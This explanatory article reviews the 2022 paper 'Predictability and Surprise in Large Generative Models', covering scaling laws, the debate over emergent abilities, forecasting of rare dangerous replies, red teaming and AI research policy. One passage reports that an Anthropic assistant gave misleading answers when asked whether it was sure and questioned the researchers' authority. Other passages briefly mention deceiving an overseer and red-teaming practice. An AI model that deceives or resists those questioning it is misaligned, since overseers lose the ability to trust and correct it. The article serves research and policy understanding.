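# "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) and Dario Amodei's case for testing and regulating AI

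## What does the paper claim, and what was Amodei's part in it?

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) is by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the paper's thirty authors. The paper uses "large generative model" to mean an AI system that learns from a very broad body of data and then produces text or other content. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the standard example at the time. The paper argues that developers can calculate beforehand how much a model's overall performance will improve if they make it larger and train it on more data with more computing power. It also argues that nobody can predict which particular tasks the larger model will be able to do, what people will type into it, or what it will produce in reply.

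Ganguli and colleagues argue that companies build bigger models because predictable returns make it easy to justify spending millions of dollars on them, but that the unpredictable details make it hard to foresee what will happen when the models are released. They write that other research had already made the points about predictability and unpredictability "explicitly or implicitly", and that their contribution is to put the two together and work out the implications.

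The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 15 February 2022, and the authors presented it in June at FAccT, a computer-science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In September Anthropic issued a two-page memo for policymakers, also titled *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which restates the thesis and lists the recommendations. The authors posted a revised text of the paper in October. They called the combination of predictability and unpredictability "unusual" in the first version and "paradoxical" in the body of the revision. "Unusual" is more accurate because, by the authors' own explanation, the two do not conflict.

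### Who wrote what

According to an appendix, Jack Clark, Deep Ganguli and Amodei wrote the paper. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led the company's policy work, conceived the first drafts and developed the arguments about developers' incentives and policy. Ganguli ran the experiments, drew the figures and helped to frame the main arguments. Amodei gave detailed feedback throughout and guided "the overall framing of the paper and experiments". He is not among the four core research contributors named in a footnote on the first page.

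It is fair to credit Amodei with a share in the thesis and the choice of evidence for it. It would be a mistake to quote the paper's remarks on, say, public computing facilities for universities as his personal opinion, because the note points to Clark for those.

Amodei's connection with the predictable half of the thesis predates the paper. The main evidence for predictability comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study from Amodei's time at OpenAI. Amodei is the last of its ten authors, a place that usually goes to a senior researcher, and according to its contribution note "provided guidance throughout the project".

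### Loss and scaling laws

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. Loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers compute loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averaging this over a large sample of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If the probability were always one in ten, the loss would be 2.30, and if it were always one, the loss would be zero.

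Kaplan and colleagues trained a large number of models and watched how the loss changed with size. The smallest had 768 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest 1.5 billion. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, in amounts from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. For compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, the fitted formula is

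L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the compute, on the assumption that the developer spends it as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. A model with a loss of 3.00 would go to 2.67, and the probability that it typically gives to the right token would rise from about 5% to about 7%. That is a modest return on a tenfold outlay, and it takes roughly a million times the compute to halve the loss.

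*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the regularity of the curve mattered more to developers than its steepness. The compute formula held over eight orders of magnitude, so a company could train a handful of small, cheap models and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it. Similar formulas exist for model size (exponent 0.076) and quantity of data (0.095). Each applies only when nothing else is in short supply. Ganguli and colleagues compare size, data and training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, in which too little of one limits the yield. They also report that developers use the formulas to set budgets, to test whether a new design beats a bigger version of the old one, and to detect probable bugs when a large model falls short of its forecast.

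This half of the thesis has needed two corrections, one to the formula and one to the advice on dividing compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the line must flatten somewhere, because even a perfect predictor cannot be certain of the next word, but their formula has no term for that floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a power law without that term, extrapolated from smaller models, predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion parameters (12B). Kaplan and colleagues had also advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and rather little into more data, and in February 2022 Ganguli and colleagues still wrote that scaling laws could accurately predict the right proportions. Within months, DeepMind's 70B Chinchilla had outperformed the company's 280B Gopher with equal compute and about four times as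 much data. By DeepMind's analysis, GPT-3 and its contemporaries had been trained on too little text for their size.

None of this refutes the claim that loss is predictable. Scaling studies have disagreed, partly because they relied on small runs, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that with rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold even for models of a few million parameters, provided that researchers extrapolate carefully. The most convincing evidence is a forecast that Marin, a team that publishes open language models, registered before the largest run in its Delphi series, a 25B model. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast, which used 300 times less compute than the run.

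### Why a smooth average can hide jumps

Loss is an average over very many predictions, and any one task accounts for a tiny share of them. Suppose the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million, and moving to a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The larger model has learnt to add, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.000005, too little to see on the curve.

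Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where daily conditions are less predictable than seasonal averages because single data points vary far more. A forecaster can be sure in January that July will be warmer without knowing whether it will rain on the 14th. The comparison shows that the two halves of the thesis can both be true, but not that abilities really jump. It also explains little, because daily weather scatters around its seasonal mean, whereas a model series that has learnt addition does not usually unlearn it at the next size up. Ganguli and colleagues admit that it is "not clear when or why this happens".

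An analogy that Kaplan and colleagues drew two years earlier seems more accurate. They observed that the smooth growth of a whole economy doesn't show which technologies are behind it, and warned that smooth gains in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Their study, with Amodei as senior author, established that loss improves predictably with scale. It also raised the concern that capabilities may be less predictable, but only as a conjecture in its closing discussion.

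Newer measurements support the point that average loss is a poor guide to performance on individual tasks. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that average loss can follow a smooth curve while some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off, and a few get worse. That is a wider range of behaviour than sudden jumps alone.

### Four features and three kinds of surprise

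The paper breaks the thesis down into four features of large generative models: smooth scaling of general performance, abrupt scaling of specific abilities, open-ended inputs and open-ended outputs. Smooth general scaling includes a stronger claim, that loss falls predictably, and a weaker one, that models with a lower loss also do better, on average, at many practical tasks. On the weaker claim, the authors say only that loss "tends to correlate loosely" with performance, and they add in a footnote that this implies nothing about any particular task.

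The other features are all sources of surprise, but they surprise different people at different times.

Abrupt scaling concerns models that do not exist yet. A specific ability stays near zero, or near what guessing would achieve, over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply, so that a developer who has tested the small versions thoroughly can still be wrong about the large one. The evidence in the paper consists of three results that other teams had published, on arithmetic, a broad knowledge exam and programming. (The arithmetic comes from the GPT-3 paper, of which Amodei was also the last author.)

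A finished model can still surprise people, because users can type anything and an ability may go unnoticed until somebody tries the input that brings it out. The paper's example is *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players could steer it to any topic, and Ganguli and colleagues conclude that a product with one apparent purpose had "the full range of GPT-3 capabilities".

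The account is more qualified in the source they cite, a post by the game's developer, nickwalton00 (2020). The developer explained that GPT-2, an older and weaker model, wrote the first response to any custom prompt, to prevent backdoor access to OpenAI's system. The rest of the game ran on GPT-3, but on a version that the company had retrained on text adventures, with some tokens disabled, and that was given only about the last thousand tokens of the story. The developer called the game a poor test of what GPT-3 could do in general. The example therefore shows that an interface can let through much more than its makers intended. It is weaker as an example of an unknown ability, because the developer had foreseen the problem and tried to block it.

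Open-ended outputs are still a problem even when the input is fixed and the ability is familiar. The authors asked an Anthropic assistant with about 50B parameters to tell them something offensive. It instead listed offences by other AI systems. It gave the wrong year for IBM's Watson and misdescribed the error, and for Microsoft's chatbot Tay it misdescribed only the error. When the authors asked whether it was sure, the model gave misleading answers and questioned their authority to ask.

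Critics of the paper's thesis have mostly disputed the jumps in ability, and in particular how researchers measure them. Even if they are entirely right and every ability grows smoothly under a suitable measure, a developer would still not know about an ability that nobody had thought to measure, or how the model would reply to a given question on a given day.

### The authors' own experiments

Ganguli ran three experiments for the paper, on a series of Anthropic language models of increasing size, of which the largest had 52B parameters.

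One experiment illustrates predictability. It tested whether a language model could recommend films, a job for which companies normally build specialised systems. The data were a million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 6,000 people had given to about 4,000 films. Each prompt stated a person's age, gender and occupation, listed up to 500 of that person's earlier ratings, and left the rating of another film blank. The model's forecast was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gave to each. The measure of accuracy was root-mean-square error, where lower is better and random guessing scores 1.91.

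The error fell smoothly with size, from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. The largest model narrowly beat a simple baseline that ignores personal taste and uses average ratings, which scores 0.98. The best specialised system scored 0.82. When the authors extended the trend, they found that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that score, some 15,000 times the size of their largest. They more or less call the figure incredible, but still consider it useful because it gives a company a reason not to spend money on this approach. A developer could therefore have forecast this specific ability, which is consistent with the thesis because the authors thought that abrupt jumps occur in a minority of tasks.

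The second experiment was about harm. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and the news organisation ProPublica had found its scores inaccurate and racially biased. Ganguli and colleagues used ProPublica's data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to ask their models whether each person would commit another crime within two years. They took the wording from an earlier experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had asked ordinary people the same question. Each prompt began with 50 labelled examples, then gave the defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record, with or without race. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

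| | 52B model, race left out | 52B model, race stated | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 63% | 66% |
| False-positive rate, Black defendants relative to white | 1.5 | 2.21 | 1.92 |
| False-positive rate, Black defendants | | 30% | 45% |
| False-positive rate, white defendants | | 12.6% | 24% |

A false positive here is a person whom the system expected to reoffend and who did not. In a fair system, by this standard, the ratio would be 1. With race in the prompt the language model was more lopsided than COMPAS, yet it wrongly flagged fewer people of either race. Since it was also less accurate overall, it presumably missed more of those who did reoffend. (The two rates for the model in fact give a ratio of about 2.4, not 2.21, a discrepancy that the authors do not explain.)

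The authors were surprised less by the bias than by the ability of a general text predictor to do this task at all, when nobody had built it to. They stress that nobody should use language models for this purpose. They also warn that no single algorithm can satisfy all the many measures of fairness at once. On another measure, the ratio of accuracy between the two groups, they saw no clear trend with model size. Data of this kind contain measurement errors and biases of their own, and comparisons with a proprietary program are never quite exact.

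The results of this experiment do not fit the phrase "such abrupt emergence", which the February text uses to introduce it. Accuracy rose gradually with model size, and the false-positive ratio, in the paper's words, "increases smoothly" from around 12B parameters. A developer who had run the test on a series of smaller models could have seen the harm coming. But no developer had a reason to think of the test, and that problem comes from open-ended inputs, not from jumps.

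The remaining experiment, on toxicity, showed the same pattern. The researchers drew 1,000 snippets of text from the internet, half of them toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable), and had each model write 25 continuations of every snippet. An automatic detector scored the continuations from 0 to 1. After adjusting for the toxicity of the snippets, the researchers found that toxicity rose smoothly with model size. DeepMind had seen a very similar trend in its Gopher models. Individual replies remained hard to predict, but the average over thousands of replies changed about as smoothly as the loss, although toxicity got worse as the loss improved.

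The models differed by a few hundredths on the detector's scale, and the authors say they do not know how a human reader would perceive a gap of that size. People often disagree about texts with the same score, and detectors of this type are known to be biased against some minority groups.

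## Do abilities really appear without warning?

Ganguli and colleagues illustrate abrupt jumps in ability with three results from other research. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6B parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13B version got 8% and the 175B version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models were tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. No version below 6B reached 30%, but the 280B version scored 60%. The third result comes from a family of Google models that write computer programs. The share of their programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% at 68B parameters to 13% at 138B, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude in model size.

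Of these examples, only the arithmetic has the "hockey stick" shape that "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" describes. The Google models scored twice as high when they doubled in size, and the largest still failed about seven times out of eight. The two Gopher figures come from models more than forty times apart in size, so they fit a steady rise as well as a jump. Ganguli and colleagues' impression, which they call anecdotal, was that jumps occur "in only a minority of tasks" but are "not especially rare".

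Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) introduced the name used in most of the later debate, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they infer that nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. The definition leaves open how to establish that a model lacks an ability. In practice researchers rely on test scores, and the main objection concerns that reliance.

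### How marking can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. They quote a sentence from the Anthropic paper to illustrate the view they oppose.

Their argument starts from the same scaling laws as the predictable half of the thesis. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as a model grows. The probability p that the model gets any one token right then rises smoothly too, because p is e raised to the power of minus the loss. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long, and that a perfect answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of earning the point is

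accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of four digits, with one token per digit, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy per digit | All four digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 0.4% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 6% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.4 |
| 99% | 96% | 0.04 |

A model that improves from 10% to 50% accuracy per digit has learnt a great deal, but its score for whole four-digit answers rises only from almost zero to about 6%. An equal gain, from 50% to 90%, then adds about 60 points. In both cases, the average number of wrong digits per answer falls by 1.6. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At 25% per digit, a model should get about one sum in 250 right, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 sums, and the researcher will record that it cannot add.

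Run backwards, the formula gives an estimate of GPT-3's accuracy per digit. If the sums had four-digit answers, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% per digit. That looks like a fairly steady climb, since model size roughly doubles in the first step and grows thirteenfold in the second. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede is not really true. A model that misaligns the columns, for example, will get several digits wrong together.

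The authors tested the argument on GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing marking, the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The authors then marked the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must change to correct an answer, and performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, every model scored above chance even with all-or-nothing marking, and accuracy fell with answer length about as the formula predicts.

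Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, a public collection of tasks for language models. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules showed signs of a jump. More than 92% of the jumps in another researcher's hand-compiled list appeared under just two rules: exact match with the target text, and choosing the right option from a list. Google's LaMDA models jumped on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the true answer. Schaeffer and his colleagues also produced an "emergent" ability to reconstruct images in small networks, where nobody had reported one, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

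This is strong evidence that marking contributes to the jumps, but weaker evidence that the underlying progress is predictable. Only four sizes of GPT-3 were available to the public at the time, and the largest, at 175B parameters, was 26 times the size of the next, at 6.7B. Four data points reveal little about what happens in such a gap. Schaeffer nevertheless drew a reassuring conclusion, telling Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

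### Explaining a jump is not forecasting it

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists think the work does not fully dispel the notion of emergence. One problem is that people who use a model for sums need the whole answer to be right. An answer with three of its four digits correct is still wrong, and a program with one fatal error does not run. Measured by fully correct answers, GPT-3 did go from almost nothing to 80%, and more lenient scoring would not have made the smaller versions more useful to these people.

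A more serious difficulty is whether anyone could have used the smooth curve to predict the jump. Someone very possibly could have for addition. A developer who had measured success rates of 32% and then 53% per digit could have guessed that a much larger model would get most sums right. If the same is true of other abilities, Ganguli and colleagues would have given readers a more accurate picture by saying that developers can forecast jumps, because the jumps could have been predicted from the underlying probabilities.

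But to predict an ability this way, a developer must know in advance which task to measure, have an answer key for it, and know how many steps must all succeed. Addition easily meets these conditions, but an ability such as deceiving an overseer doesn't, because nobody has a list of correct answers whose probability they could plot. A fair test would give a forecaster everything known about the smaller models, hide the largest model's results, and ask for a prediction of its score. Rescoring old outputs when the largest model's results are already known is much easier.

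Schaeffer's later work makes the difficulty worse. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and checked, question by question, how closely various scores followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability on the options offered, rescaled to add up to one, the share of such questions fell to 40%. It fell further when they marked the model's most probable option right or wrong.

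A multiple-choice score is hard to forecast because it also depends on the wrong options. Suppose that a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 2% to 4% and that of a wrong option from 1% to 5%. (The remaining probability goes to text that is not among the options.) The model has become better at predicting the right answer, but it now chooses the wrong one. A forecaster would have to predict both changes. The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps in the earlier study but did little or nothing to restore the link with compute, so a measure that smooths out jumps can still be hard to forecast.

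### How many tasks are predictable?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) individually re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had reported that performance follows a simple function of the loss. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 included tasks with sudden breakthroughs, but also tasks on which better models did worse, tasks on which performance rose and fell, and tasks with heavy noise or no trend. Jumps may well be a minority, as Ganguli and colleagues thought, but in this sample so are tasks with a dependable trend. The 2022 paper's contrast between steady progress and abrupt jumps leaves out many of the other ways performance can be unpredictable.

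Small changes in the set-up could alter the result. Lourie and colleagues were able to compare ten tasks from the earlier study with a second project that had used some of the same training data, and three of the ten showed different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Measuring the loss on different text could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed to produce the better model.

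The 39% figure comes from one study's tasks and models and may not hold elsewhere. Lourie and colleagues say better techniques may overcome the problem, much as training neural networks went from an art to a routine. A year later, *Small-Scale Experiments* repeats the figure and concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

The same paper also reports, more encouragingly, that models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities when their loss is equal, whatever their size or design. This fits with the reversals that Lourie and colleagues saw when they compared models trained on different data. This finding suggests that loss is the right thing for a developer to watch, though performance on a given task may still change sharply as loss falls. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite one result suggesting that abilities become predictable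 only once loss has fallen below a certain threshold, which is of little help to a developer whose models are still above it.

Some jumps remain even under more lenient scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes cases in which researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points and the results fall into two clusters, one much better at the task than the other. As models get larger, the share of runs in the better cluster can grow gradually, so the average over many runs rises smoothly. But a company that trains a single very large model sees only one result, and that model either has the ability or doesn't.

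### Forecasting rare replies

Anthropic has had some success with a different kind of forecast. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take a finished model and predict what it will do when given far more prompts than anyone could test. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the scaling-law study, is a co-author.

Rare failures become likely when a model answers enough prompts. If each prompt has one chance in 100,000 of producing a dangerous reply, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the problem. Over 100,000 prompts, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 63%. Prompts also differ greatly, and a few of them usually account for much of the danger. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of a bad reply to each test prompt, even when the model behaved well every time. They take the logarithm of the ten highest values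 twice, after which the results should lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probability of a bad reply in a much larger set of prompts.

They tested the method on four Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of cases. In a broader set of trials, which predicted the single worst prompt from as few as 100 examples, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical method. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

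The method relies on test prompts that resemble those real users will send, and developers must identify a bad behaviour before they can measure it. It reduces the surprises that come from open-ended inputs and outputs. But because it can only test a model that already exists, it doesn't show what a larger one will be able to do.

### Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking

A recent case shows how hard it is to classify a real surprise. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The company gave a group of organisations access to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, but did not release the model generally. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model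 on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

That makes the case a good illustration of general training producing a specific and dangerous skill, but it doesn't settle whether the skill came without warning. A company can expect an ability it did not train for, and anyone who teaches a model to understand and repair code might expect it to get better at finding flaws to exploit. But that expectation would count as a forecast only if someone had put a number on it before the training run, as Marin did when it registered a predicted loss for its 25B model.

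It is also unclear whether the ability jumped in the sense of the 2022 paper. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best. But these are two successive products, and Anthropic does not publish their sizes, so outsiders cannot plot the skill against scale as they could for GPT-3. The marking argument may apply here too, because an attack on a computer system succeeds only if every step in a series succeeds. If an attack takes ten steps and a model improves from 80% to 95% on each, its rate of complete success rises from 11% to 60%. That would seem sudden to a defender, but perhaps not to a developer who had measured the separate steps. Anthropic did discover the skill by testing the model before any general release, which is consistent with the view that developers cannot rely on extrapolation alone.

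### Does general performance still rise predictably?

Results on individual tasks are irregular, but averages over dozens of tasks show clearer trends, and this part of the thesis has held up better. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of models that set records from September 2024 onwards and found a rise of 14 points a year.

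Epoch's trend line uses data from 1 September 2026, so it is a forecast for later models. For early November it predicts a score of about 168, with a 90% range from roughly 164 to 174. A model could be about five months ahead of the line and still fall within that range. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, a later record that lies inside the range for any date from early September to early December. Scores for the same model also vary slightly between sources. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, has 161 in the data behind the trend line and 162 in Lee's comparison.

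The trend has changed before, however. Until September 2024, the record rose by only about 6 points a year. The faster rise began with OpenAI's o1 models, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Extending the older line to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, roughly 22 points below the newer line. General performance improved smoothly before and after the change, but the change itself could not have been predicted from the earlier trend.

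This does not count against the scaling laws, which predict loss. The benchmark index measures success at chosen tasks, and Epoch plots it over time, so its slope depends on how much companies spend and what new methods they invent. Neither factor appears in the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. A developer could forecast the loss of its next model almost perfectly and still be wrong about the model's score on the index.

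Like average loss, the index also hides differences between abilities. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall and had set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. A high score does not guarantee good work, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

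## What did the paper ask developers and governments to do?

Ganguli and colleagues expected companies to keep developing large models despite their unpredictable abilities, because other aspects of scaling are predictable. A developer can use scaling laws to estimate the cost of reducing a model's loss. If a valuable product improves smoothly as the loss falls, the developer can also estimate the return. Most speculative research has an open-ended cost and an uncertain result, so a project with a known cost and a fairly predictable return is much easier to justify.

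The cost estimate is more reliable than the estimate of the return, since later studies found that performance on many tasks does not follow the loss dependably. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" partly addresses this problem. A search company cannot tell which queries a better model will help with, but it earns its money on average performance over all queries, which is steadier than performance on a single task. This is little help to a firm whose product depends on one particular ability.

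The authors saw other motives for building large models besides profit. Researchers want them for work in fields such as medicine and law, and for testing new algorithms. An impressive model also attracts engineers, helps to sell a company's other services and adds to national pride. The barriers to entry they described were the expense, the shortage of engineers, known faults such as bias and invented facts, and the lack of any agreed standard for safe release. They still predicted that more and more organisations would build larger models and want to release them.

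Events since GPT-3 gave these claims some support. OpenAI announced that model in May 2020. By January 2022, according to the timeline in Anthropic's policy memo, developers in five countries had announced nine more models with over 100B parameters, including Huawei's 200B Pan-Gu and a 530B model from Microsoft and Nvidia. Developers were quick to imitate something that costs millions of dollars, but the timeline cannot show which motive mattered most, and it lists announcements, not releases. The paper's claim that companies release models before they understand them rests on individual cases such as Microsoft's Tay, which launched without proper scrutiny and produced hateful language.

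"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also found that academia's share of compute-heavy AI results had fallen sharply. The largest experiments used over 300,000 times as much compute as those of a decade earlier. Around 2012, a graduate student could train AlexNet, one of the larger models of its day, on a desktop machine for a few thousand dollars. The exact share is uncertain. Danny Hernandez, who did the analysis, sorted results mainly by the first author's employer and counted people with a dual affiliation as industry, which overstates industry's share. The data also omit the models that companies run inside search engines and self-driving cars, which has the opposite effect.

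### Computing power for universities

Academics struggle to study the faults of large models if they cannot train the models themselves and can use them only on a company's terms. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" therefore asked governments to consider "National Research Clouds", which would give academics free or heavily subsidised computing, and to fund technical staff who would otherwise go to industry. The paper argued that the cost was modest by the standards of physics. The Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion and a model like GPT-3 between $1 million and $10 million, so the collider's budget would have paid for at least 500 such models.

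Cheap computing could create more developers, some of them careless. The authors concede in a footnote that this could make safe development harder to coordinate, but they consider the added risk small because industry is already producing new developers and academics have much less incentive to release commercial products. They overlook noncommercial releases, which also matter because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. According to the paper, the largest free and public language models of the time came from two open research collaborations, BigScience and EleutherAI. Those models were, however, ten to a hundred times smaller than industry's.

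AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged the US government to rethink its planned National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). They argued that the government would have to license the computing infrastructure from the few companies that already dominated AI, so public money meant to "democratize" research would entrench those companies and make them harder to regulate. The institutes wanted to spend the money instead on scholarships, neglected disciplines and public control of the technology.

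Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Now's criticism but do not answer it. They leave governments to examine the long-term effects of empowering particular providers. An opinion article in The Hill, whose authors included three academics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, responded to the criticism more directly. It proposed that the government pay for commercial cloud credits in the short term while building a public cloud for the long term.

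The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). AI Now's Sarah Myers West was still sceptical that spring in an interview for Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). In September 2026 the NSF moved to make the resource permanent. It awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, and the pilot had by then served about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators has also reintroduced a bill to establish the resource in law.

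AI Now was right that the programme would rely on industry, as NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners. But two university supercomputing centres, in San Diego and Texas, will run the operations centre, so public institutions have a larger role than the critics expected. Usage figures cannot show whether the programme has made the big companies more powerful.

It has not closed the gap in compute. The $35 million pays for coordination, a portal and user support, not for computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, or 160 times the cost of the Large Hadron Collider. That total presumably covers serving customers as well as training, so it is not the price of a model. Still, a public facility to rival a leading company would no longer be cheap compared with large physics projects.

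The Biden administration launched the task force that planned the NAIRR in June 2021, eight months before the paper came out, so the paper did not start any of this. It cites the effort as an existing initiative.

### Shared knowledge of red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly, to find its faults before others do. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" recommended it as a response to open-endedness, because developers who cannot list everything a model might do can still search for the worst of it. It called for fixed sets of hostile inputs, people who probe a model through long conversations, and a plan for changing the model in response to the findings. It also asked developers to publish their red-teaming techniques, data and policy choices. Its other suggestions were "bug bounties" (prizes for showing a repeatable way to break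 a system), a commercial market in red teaming, and automated attacks to supplement human ones.

Anthropic followed its own advice within six months. In August 2022 it published a study of red teaming, again with Ganguli as first author, and released nearly 39,000 of the attacks its testers had written. By the end of 2023 it was also working on automating the process. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023), an Anthropic co-founder, told the US Senate that AI systems could generate problematic inputs, observe how a model responds, and then train it to behave better. He described "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" alongside the red-teaming research.

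In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, voluntarily promised the White House that they would have their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, share information about risks, and make it easier for third parties to find and report weaknesses. These promises closely match the recommendation, but they included no penalty for breaking them.

The resemblance is poor evidence of influence. Red teaming was already common in computer security, and the February paper cites earlier proposals to apply it to AI. The August study came from the same research group and may well have happened without the February paper. Kaplan's statement shows that Anthropic brought the paper to legislators' attention, but this was five months after the companies made their promises.

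### Who controls the developers

The cautiously worded recommendation on governance comes closest to regulation. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" said it "may be prudent" to explore structures that change companies' incentives if models kept growing in ability and cost. It suggested bodies that could publicly censure a developer, shared best practices, and government support for auditors and for monitoring AI systems in use. It also described a hypothetical private company that elected board members to represent civil society or academia.

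Anthropic already had a plan of this kind. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company had written an earlier version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021. The plan therefore came before the paper and may have influenced it.

Anthropic created the trust because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but that alone does not make them answerable to the public. The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the directors, at first one out of five and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Unlike in the paper's proposal, universities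 and civil society groups have no say in who represents them, because Anthropic's board chose the first trustees and the trustees choose their successors.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, but that majority was fragile. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), the trust controlled four of seven seats in early October, but one of the four was vacant. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, holding the deciding vote in a tie.

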